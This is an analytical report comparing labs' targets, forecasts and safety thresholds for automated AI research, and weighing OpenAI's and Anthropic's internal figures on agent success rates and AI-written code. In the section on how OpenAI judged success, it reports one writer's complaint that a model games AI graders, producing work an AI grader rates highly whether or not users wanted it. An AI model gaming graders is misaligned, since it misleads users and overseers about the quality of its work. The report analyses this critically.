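In an interview around March 2026, Pachocki distinguished the two systems by how long they can work alone and how specific their instructions must be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). A researcher might give an intern a particular idea for improving a model, or ask it to run an evaluation differently. He didn't expect any system in 2026 to handle instructions as vague as "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment".

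He added that anyone who wants an intern to build something larger still has to supply the overall vision and decide which pieces fit together. This resembles Epoch AI's distinction between AI that collaborates (AL3) and AI that leads (AL4).

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target by its own measurements, but its description of an intern had changed. An intern was now "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is more precise than Pachocki's wording from the year before because it gives a task length, but it no longer requires the interns to speed up OpenAI's researchers.

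The definition doesn't give a success rate either, which matters a lot for long tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours. An intern that only sometimes finishes a job of several days may satisfy some people but be useless to a manager with a deadline.

The word "intern" also suggests a comparison with human interns. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. A model could be more useful than an intern because it does short tasks quickly and cheaply, even if it could not complete a task that takes days.

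The 2028 target changed more. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated" researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for one that "can work under human supervision" and advance both alignment and deep learning, the science behind current AI. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as setting its own research questions and needing less human input, which is more specific than OpenAI's wording.

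OpenAI may not have lowered its ambitions. An AI could deliver a project autonomously while people choose which projects to fund, much as a professor supervises postdoctoral researchers who run their own projects. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on the same day as the new definitions, Pachocki (2026) gives a reason to keep people involved even if the AI doesn't need them. He considers keeping people part of the process harder than automating AI research.

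Still, the new wording is easier to satisfy. A lab could call its system supervised whether people approved a finished project once a month or corrected its work every hour. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to know how often people stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

OpenAI has not published a date for full RSI, meaning RSI with no people involved. It said in September that it didn't yet know how to get there safely, and in November that its reports on automated research "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". But Pachocki writes in his essay that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because he believes a lab can't stay at the frontier otherwise. These statements are compatible if OpenAI wants AI to do a growing share of its research but hasn't decided to remove people from it. They leave open what OpenAI would do with a system that could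 do the research without people.

Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki also strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with systems increasingly driving their own development in the next few years, though he doesn't give a specific year. He thinks that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI slowed down voluntarily for more than a few months, it could easily miss its March 2028 target for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

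### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic's best-known dates are for "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when necessary. A company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer.

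Anthropic made the forecast firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might also be considerably further off. He gave a similar range for when one generation of AI will autonomously build the next, which implies 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest.

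These are forecasts, mostly of what *could* happen. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by early 2027, Anthropic will have been wrong, but it won't have broken a promise. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is also broader than an automated AI researcher, so an automated researcher might come first and help produce the rest of the capabilities.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds for a narrower event, AI building its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his figures imply about a 30% chance that it happens during 2028. That chance rises to about 43% (30/70) if it has not happened by the end of 2027. His figures also leave about a 40% chance that it happens after 2028 or never.

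Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the odds of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. His forecast is for something more demanding than OpenAI's target, since he allows no human involvement and OpenAI allows supervision. He presumably gives a supervised researcher better odds over the same period, so his 60% doesn't imply that he doubts OpenAI's date. But his figures don't give a probability for OpenAI's target, which is set for March 2028, nine months before the end of the year.

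Anthropic has made a more modest forecast. In June 2026 it wrote that if the existing trend continued, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Its warning that systems capable of full RSI "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), doesn't give a year.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tends to give later dates than Amodei. In January 2026 he estimated a 50% chance, roughly, that AI with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. That estimate is for general ability, and Google DeepMind has announced no date for an automated AI researcher. Hassabis also said it was still unclear whether AI could improve itself without human involvement.

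In April 2025, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI development within 12 to 18 months, or by about October 2026. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. He gave no date for superintelligence or an automated researcher, so the July statement is best read as an aspiration.

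Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027. Such a system could presumably do AI research. But Musk was forecasting AI progress in general, and xAI has not turned his forecast into a target for automating its own research.

### Definitions in the safety frameworks

The labs give more exact definitions in their safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and how the labs would respond to them. A threshold in these documents describes a capability that would require stronger precautions, so the lab has a reason to specify what would count as reaching it. Thresholds are not targets or forecasts, and they have no dates.

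The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that when OpenAI later asked its researchers a similar question, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The survey was small and measured preference rather than the impact that the threshold requires.

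A model reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", if it either is a superhuman research scientist or produces generational improvements in models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt further development at Critical until it had worked out what safeguards such a model requires.

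Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had two levels in its 2025 versions. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. For the higher one, AI had to cause two years' worth of progress in one year, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold meant growth of

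$$35^2 \approx 1{,}000$$

times in a single year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but a doubling of the pace remained a yardstick in its later discussion of how much its models speed up research.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines separate levels for automating AI research and accelerating it. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully do the work of *any* team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at about the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. The cost condition is useful because an AI that could replace a ten-person team but cost as much as a thousand people would have little immediate effect on the pace of research.

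The thresholds for speed can be compared with the 2027 forecasts. Suppose, as *AI 2027* does, that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to AI progress. If AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by $m$ and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress speeds up by roughly

$$\frac{m + 1}{2}$$

Anthropic's doubling then requires $m = 3$, and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up requires $m = 9$. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches Anthropic's level in January 2027 and passes OpenAI's between March and August. Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain in algorithmic progress would make the overall pace about 5.5 times as fast, just above OpenAI's level. The comparison is loose because the labs measure progress in different ways, but it suggests that both forecasts describe something OpenAI would have classed as Critical.

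### The milestones compared

The table compares the labs' milestones with those in the two forecasts. "Not stated" means the lab or forecaster set no requirement, so a system could meet the definition with any value.

| Milestone | Kind and date | Task length | Human role | Copies | Required effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automated alignment researcher | Target; in time to solve alignment by July 2027 | Not stated | People check that it is trustworthy | Not stated | Solve superintelligence alignment within four years |
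| OpenAI, research intern | Target; September 2026 | Some tasks of a few days | People direct it | Not stated | None in the 2026 definition; "meaningfully accelerate" researchers in 2025 |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | Target; March 2028 | "Larger research projects" | People supervise | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei and Anthropic, powerful AI | Forecast; late 2026 or early 2027 | Hours, days or weeks | People set tasks and answer questions | Millions | Not stated |
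| Clark, AI that builds its successor | Forecast; 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Development of a whole model | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | Threshold; no date | Not stated | Researchers use it as an assistant | Help equal to one engineer per researcher | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Threshold; no date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Superhuman research ability, or progress 5 times as fast for several months |
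| Anthropic, lower level (2025) | Threshold; no date | An entry-level researcher's whole job | None within that job | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, higher level (2025) | Threshold; no date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Progress twice as fast |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Threshold; no date | All the work of any AI research team | None within the team | Not stated, but at similar cost to the team | Not stated |
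| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Threshold; no date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Substantially faster than historical rates |
| Aschenbrenner, main forecast | Forecast; end of 2027 | Projects of weeks | None needed | Equivalent of 100 million researchers | Algorithmic progress 10 times as fast |
| Aschenbrenner, nearly automated researcher | Forecast; 2027 or 2028 | Over 90% of the job | People do or supervise the rest | Not stated | Progress at least 3 times as fast |
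| Kokotajlo and colleagues, superhuman coder | Scenario; March 2027 | All coding | People manage it and supply research taste | 200,000 | Algorithmic progress 4 times as fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | Scenario; September 2027 | All AI research | People can barely follow | 300,000 | Algorithmic progress 50 times as fast |

Even task length is hard to compare, because the forecasters more often described the jobs AI would do than how long the tasks would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads influential forecasts as implying that by 2027 AI will be able to do tasks alone that take people years. He thinks some forecasts, including the original *AI 2027*, overestimate AI on real research. OpenAI's "larger research projects" could be much shorter than those multi-year tasks. A system that could finish a three-month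 project would reasonably count as doing one, even if it couldn't sustain a research programme for two years.

OpenAI's 2028 target also requires less skill than the system *AI 2027* describes for September 2027, which is better at AI research than any person. OpenAI hasn't said how good its researcher must be, so an AI that produced competent but unexciting projects could qualify. Such an AI could still be very valuable to a lab with many sensible ideas and nobody free to try them, but it would help less if the lab was short of good ideas.

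The labs' targets and the forecasts differ most in how many copies of the AI would run and how much they would speed up progress. For example, in March 2028 OpenAI could have an AI that completes three-month projects under supervision, but costs as much per copy to run as a human researcher. If OpenAI ran 500 copies on its existing chips, shared with the human staff, its models might improve 1.3 times as fast as they would without AI. OpenAI would then have met its target as published, but it would fall far short of Aschenbrenner's main forecast, which required the equivalent of 100 million researchers and ten times the pace.

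OpenAI's target more closely resembles the nearly automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's slower timetable. Even in that timetable, he expected progress to be at least three times as fast, whereas OpenAI has not promised a specific speed-up.

OpenAI wants its automated researcher to advance alignment as well as deep learning, while the intelligence explosion that forecasters describe requires only that AI get better at improving AI. OpenAI could therefore build a system that speeds up capability research and still miss its target if that system didn't help with alignment.

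OpenAI's Critical threshold, which describes a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up, is the closest match in its documents to the September 2027 AI researcher in *AI 2027*. A supervised AI researcher of ordinary ability could meet OpenAI's March 2028 target without crossing that threshold. If the system were as capable as the one in *AI 2027*, OpenAI's 2025 rules would have required the company to halt further development until it had suitable safeguards.

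## Did OpenAI reach its research-intern target?

OpenAI probably met its research-intern target by the definition it gave when it announced success on 6 September 2026. Under that definition, however, people can still direct the work, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents seldom finish multi-day tasks without help. No outside organisation appears to have checked the claim.

Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI reports. The first, published with the announcement, mainly covers how much researchers use AI. The second, published on 18 November, has better figures on how often the AI succeeds alone. Both concern coding agents, programs that let a model write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI's is called Codex.

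Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Pachocki identified the intern he had wanted as GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released three days before the announcement. But the success rates in the September report cover January to July, so they mostly describe earlier models, although OpenAI's staff may have had early versions of Astra for part of that time.

### How much the agents were doing

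By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

The figure measures how long agents run, which can differ greatly from how much work they do. It may therefore sound like three additional researchers for every human one, as eWeek noted, without representing that much extra work. An agent that watches a training run for 16 hours overnight logs two workdays, though a person might have checked it in ten minutes the next morning. An agent that takes ten minutes to write a program that would take a person all day logs about 2% of a workday.

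The November report gives a higher figure for October, 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, but this is an average per calendar day, weekends included, so it isn't directly comparable with the August figure. If researchers work five days a week, it equals about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, more than twice the August figure. Infobae reports an elevenfold increase since May, which implies about 0.5 agent-workdays per calendar day in May, or 0.7 per human workday. That fits OpenAI's earlier statement that people still worked more hours than agents before June.

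Spending rose about as fast. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the median at $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 in August to $11,000 in September and $23,000 in October. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do, and some of the increase could come from a switch to more expensive models.

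Much of this spending goes to agents that work in parallel. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% ran at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These peaks may include helpers that an agent starts, as OpenAI's September figures did.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and the September report. The number appears in a passage on agent use, so it presumably counts the text and code that agents generate. It almost certainly doesn't mean 124 times as much research, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with figures like these.

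OpenAI also sorted the agents' tokens by kind of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of the tokens were for research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a very small share of the tokens.

Tokens are a poor measure of planning, though. A decision to abandon a project might take one sentence, while the project's code takes up a thousand pages. Planning would therefore account for a small share of tokens even if agents made some of the decisions. OpenAI provides better evidence of who was in charge when it states directly that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

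Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where those questions went instead. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the agents' answers were at least somewhat useful, since researchers would otherwise probably have kept asking their colleagues.

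In August, experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents.

### How often they succeeded alone

Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

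These rates exclude tasks that an agent completed with help. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If 20 of every 100 tasks succeeded unaided in that period, more than 20 others succeeded with help. Some of those might have succeeded anyway, since a researcher can interrupt an agent that was about to solve the problem, so the unaided rates may understate what the agents could do if left alone.

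The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table combines the specific tasks that OpenAI and iXBT list with the broader categories in TechRadar's account, which cover August to October.

| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole category) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (whole category) | 43% |
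| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents did best at monitoring, explaining and reporting, and much worse at building things that other work depends on. The 29% for environments is a bigger limitation than its place in the table suggests, because a subtle mistake in a training environment can spoil every experiment that uses it, while misreading a graph wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. A research intern also spends a lot of time on this sort of building.

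TechRadar also reports that tasks an agent appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. Researchers still saved a lot of time on some tasks, such as trying out an experimental tool, which now took one day instead of several.

### How OpenAI judged success

METR timed people on its test tasks, but OpenAI couldn't do the same for its researchers' daily work because each job is done only once. Instead it used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI system that labels the records of agents' work. For the September figures, OpenAI estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and looked for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. It dropped cases with uncertain outcomes, and it left any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users out of its chart of success over time.

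Each of these steps can change the result. If the classifier estimates six hours for a two-hour job, an easy task goes into the harder group and raises that group's success rate. Now suppose that for every 100 tasks with a clear outcome, 35 of them successes, the classifier couldn't judge another 50. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 23% (35 out of 150) to 57% (85 out of 150). The figure of 50 is hypothetical, but researchers often can't tell for months whether a result is a success or a failure.

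A classifier can also pass bad work. If agents succeed at 30% of tasks, and the classifier recognises 95% of the successes but passes 10% of the failures, it will report a success rate of about 35%. The error could grow if newer models get better at producing work that looks right to another AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of its November report, is very good at finding what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one writer's impression of a model that came out after the October data, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's figures are inflated, but it is a good reason to check a sample of the labels by hand.

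OpenAI gives its own warning about the trend, which is that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A made-up example shows how far this alone could move the figures. Let agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding (the last row of the table) in both March and October. If researchers delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks in March, the overall success rate is

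$$0.2 \times 79\% + 0.8 \times 25\% \approx 36\%$$

If they delegate 50 of each in October, the success rate is 52%, up 16 points even though the agents haven't improved.

Some evidence suggests that the mix did move in this direction. The two categories OpenAI singled out for growth between January and August, technical help and monitoring, are the top two tasks in the table. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the rates and hide some of the improvement. The rise in the longer group, from 13% to 35%, is big enough that better models probably account for a good part of it, though the published figures don't show how much. OpenAI could find out by giving the March and October agents the same set of tasks.

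### From six hours to a few days

The intern is meant to handle some tasks that take a few days, but the headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours. The illustration below shows what those rates might imply for a task of 24 hours, or three working days. It places the October rates of 46% and 35% at about 3 and 6 hours, the midpoints of the two groups.

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. A 24-hour task is then like four 6-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has to get through all of them:

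$$0.35^4 \approx 0.015$$

That gives a success rate of about 1.5%. But the assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't fit OpenAI's figure for 3-hour tasks very well. If it held, agents that succeeded at 35% of 6-hour tasks would succeed at $\sqrt{0.35}$, or 59%, of 3-hour tasks, but OpenAI reports 46%. Success falls more slowly between 3 and 6 hours than it would at a constant failure rate.

The chance of failure per hour might therefore fall as tasks get longer. Some tasks are beyond an agent's ability from the start, and it fails at them early, so if it gets through the first few hours, the task is probably one that suits it. Researchers may also be more selective about which long tasks they hand over.

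A standard way to model this is to write the success rate $S$ on a task of $t$ hours as

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^k}$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, it falls with length. The two October figures give a $k$ of about 0.44. In practice, that means $-\ln S$ grows by a factor of about 1.35 each time the task doubles in length. It is 1.05 at 6 hours, and 24 hours is two doublings away, so

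$$S(24) \approx e^{-1.05 \times 1.35^2} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%, ten times the first estimate.

The formula behind the higher figure fits both data points, but this is weak support because the formula has two adjustable numbers. Both estimates also extend the data to tasks four times as long as those in the longer group, so they are best treated as a rough range. The range would have been a little lower in early September, when OpenAI made its claim. A straight line between the March and October rates gives about 42% and 31% for that time, which implies a range of roughly 1% to 12% for a 24-hour task.

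The table of tasks offers a crude check by a different route. Imagine a small project in which an agent has to build a training environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results. If its chances at each step are those in the table, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, it gets through all four with a probability of

$$0.29 \times 0.35 \times 0.79 \times 0.58 \approx 0.05$$

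or 5%, which is inside the range. (The steps probably aren't independent, and agents that can build a good environment may well be better at launching a run too.)

So an intern that regularly completes tasks of a few days must be getting help with most of them. If it completes half of its three-day tasks but could do only 15% of such tasks unaided, people helped with at least 70% of its successes. If it could do only 1.5% unaided, that share rises to at least 97%.

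This kind of help can still save a lot of labour. A researcher could divide the 24-hour task into eight three-hour pieces, check each result and ask the agent to retry any that fail. With a success rate of 46%, each piece takes just over two attempts on average, or about 17 for the whole task. If checking an attempt takes 15 minutes, the researcher spends a little over four hours on a task that would have taken 24. Without the checks, the chance that all eight pieces are correct is about 0.2%.

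This calculation favors the agent, because an agent that has failed once often fails again for the same reason, and someone has to know how to divide up the task. The time saved also depends heavily on how quickly a person can spot a bad result. If each check takes an hour, the researcher spends 17 hours checking and saves very little. Complaints about agents' research judgement and sloppy code therefore matter even when an agent is fast and cheap.

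### What the researchers thought

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) points out that the trade was hypothetical.

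Taken literally, the headcount answer means that the median respondent would be about as happy with six colleagues and agents as with ten colleagues and no frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (10/6). If each extra person adds less than the last, the figure is lower. For instance, it is about 1.3 if output is proportional to the square root of headcount. These gains are substantial, but far smaller than 8 agent-workdays per human workday might suggest.

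This poll records how staff feel about their tools, as does OpenAI's smaller poll, in which 28 researchers compared its newest model with a human engineer. METR found that developers can overestimate how much such tools help them, and staff at the company that makes Codex may be more enthusiastic than most. Still, people who use the agents every day would know if they were mostly a nuisance, so their answers are some evidence that the agents are useful.

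The researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgement. They told OpenAI that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" (careless work that looks finished), which people had to review closely before using it on a larger scale. They thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

OpenAI also asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two of its models. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every main idea they named and said models had helped implement them. The answers for GPT-6.2 Astra were more mixed. Researchers in pre-training described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. According to Infobae, another said the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in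 post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

The change is hard to interpret because the evidence for it is a few people's memories of who said what in a long conversation, and researchers may give a tool too much or too little credit. Still, a suggestion that rescues someone else's idea is a contribution, and one that a good human intern might make. OpenAI's definition doesn't require its intern to have ideas, so some of the agents may have exceeded the target in this respect. One pre-training researcher said he thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had "no confidence" that this would last.

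The November report also shows that the number of workweeks OpenAI staff recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September. Some of the increase came from new hires, and the rest from existing researchers who moved over from other work.

### Whether the intern meets the definition

OpenAI can argue that it met its target because it said its intern would do well-defined tasks under human direction, and the agents do that every day. The frequent interventions don't count against the claim, because direction is part of the definition. Human interns also need a lot of supervision, and few managers would expect one to finish a three-day task without asking a question. The definition also doesn't require the intern to succeed most of the time. If agents complete even a tenth of three-day tasks alone and many more with help, OpenAI can truthfully say that its system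 can do some tasks of that length.

Gear Live (2026) argues that OpenAI gave itself an easy test. The company chose the goal, defined it, measured the outcome and announced the result. Gear Live also points out three qualifiers in the wording: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months.

OpenAI's earlier descriptions of the intern were more demanding. A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's MIT Technology Review article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes the planned intern as a system that could tackle tasks of a few days *independently*. It isn't clear whether Pachocki, whom Heaven interviewed, used that word. The intern would need to finish a fair share of three-day tasks alone to meet that standard, so a success rate between 1.5% and 15% would look like a failure.

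The new definition no longer requires a speed-up, but OpenAI says its findings fit a widespread impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The support channels and survey answers also suggest this. However, that impression is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up, and neither report compares teams that had agents with similar teams that didn't.

If the unaided success rate on half-day tasks really rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, the agents improved quickly, even though OpenAI's definition of a research intern is lenient.

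Outsiders can do little to check the figures. Latent.Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens and concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer. This is useful testimony from people who build things with AI, but they didn't test whether the model could do OpenAI's research tasks. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents did poorly on two open-ended research questions, but this may not apply to the intern's tasks, which are supposed to be well defined.

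METR has published an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but no comparable assessment of OpenAI's intern appears to be public. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could do a simple one by picking fifty two- or three-day tasks at random, asking researchers who hadn't worked on them whether the results were usable, and counting how often a person had stepped in.

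## How much of the research work at Anthropic, Google and Meta is done by AI?

At Anthropic, AI now does a large part of most research tasks, but people still direct or supervise all of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Google says AI writes three-quarters of its new code, but it hasn't said what share of its AI research is done by AI. Meta has published even less. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

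### Claude's share of the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Code is normally tested and reviewed before it is merged. Claude's share was a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code itself.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that went into production and could be traced to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes files that programs generate automatically. The 80% figure also leaves out a lot of research, because someone who tries ten ideas and keeps one may merge only the code for that one.

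AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still does, and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80%. It is also 80% if the engineer now writes 20 lines and Claude writes 80. The engineer's job has changed far more in the second case, although the two together produce no more code than the engineer did before.

Anthropic's output figures suggest that its engineers are closer to the first case. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times the engineer's entire 2024 output. It can have replaced at most all the code that the engineer used to write, so the great majority of Claude's code is additional.

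Additional code isn't necessarily valuable, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies for researchers' productivity, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his model. The discussion of his post includes a limiting case of Amdahl's law. Suppose that every line of code needs as much planning, discussion and other work as before. If that work takes up a share $s$ of engineers' time, even instant coding can multiply their output by at most

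$$\frac{1}{s}$$

For an eightfold rise, $s$ can't be more than an eighth, or five hours of a 40-hour week. Few engineers spend so little time on work other than coding, so either Claude has also sped up that work a great deal, or engineers now put much less thought and discussion into each line. Probably both are true.

Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about 1,000 working days, or a day and a quarter per fix, which is plausible for bugs in unfamiliar code. But Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to do this, so it presumably didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes may also have done little to improve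 the next model.

### Reviewing eight times as much code

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to review eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic now has Claude automatically check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes to the codebase. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This is a good result, because the company's checks at the time had missed all of them. However, Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes by its engineers, and the reviewer might do worse on code that Claude wrote. If Claude misunderstands what a program is for, it could write the wrong code and then approve it for the same reason. Anthropic also doesn't say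 how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and dealing with those takes up people's time.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. Their standard for good code included whether another engineer could understand it and build on it. Confusing code can work for months before it slows down engineers who need to change it, so opinions formed in the first few months may be too generous.

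### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code does what its staff ask. It sorts their sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

Another copy of Claude judges the sessions. It counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This test is fairly strict, but it can't include what happens after the session. If an engineer accepts a diagnosis and later discovers that it was wrong, the session may still count as a success.

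Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term, but a rise of 50 points would require a very large change. For example, if Claude always succeeded at 90% of the easier open-ended problems and 10% of the harder ones, the easier problems would have to grow from 20% of the total to more than 80%. Better models are a more likely explanation for most of the rise.

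The 76% isn't directly comparable with the 35% that OpenAI reported for its agents on tasks of four to eight hours, because OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, and an open-ended problem can be short. For example, an engineer might need only twenty minutes to find out why a test score dropped, even if nobody knows at the start where to look.

### The R&D Automation Index

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, presents the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index is a prototype that estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs, including research as well as code.

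Anthropic bases the index on records that people leave as they work, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It splits the work in these records into tasks, and Claude rates each task on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic then weights the ratings and adds them up to get the share of work at each level.

For example, a researcher might post that she asked Claude why a model had done badly on a benchmark. Claude reran the test with different settings, found that the model's answers were in the wrong format, and wrote a fix, which she approved. This would be AL4, because Claude did most of the task from a general request. If she had suspected the format herself and told Claude which settings to try, it would be AL3.

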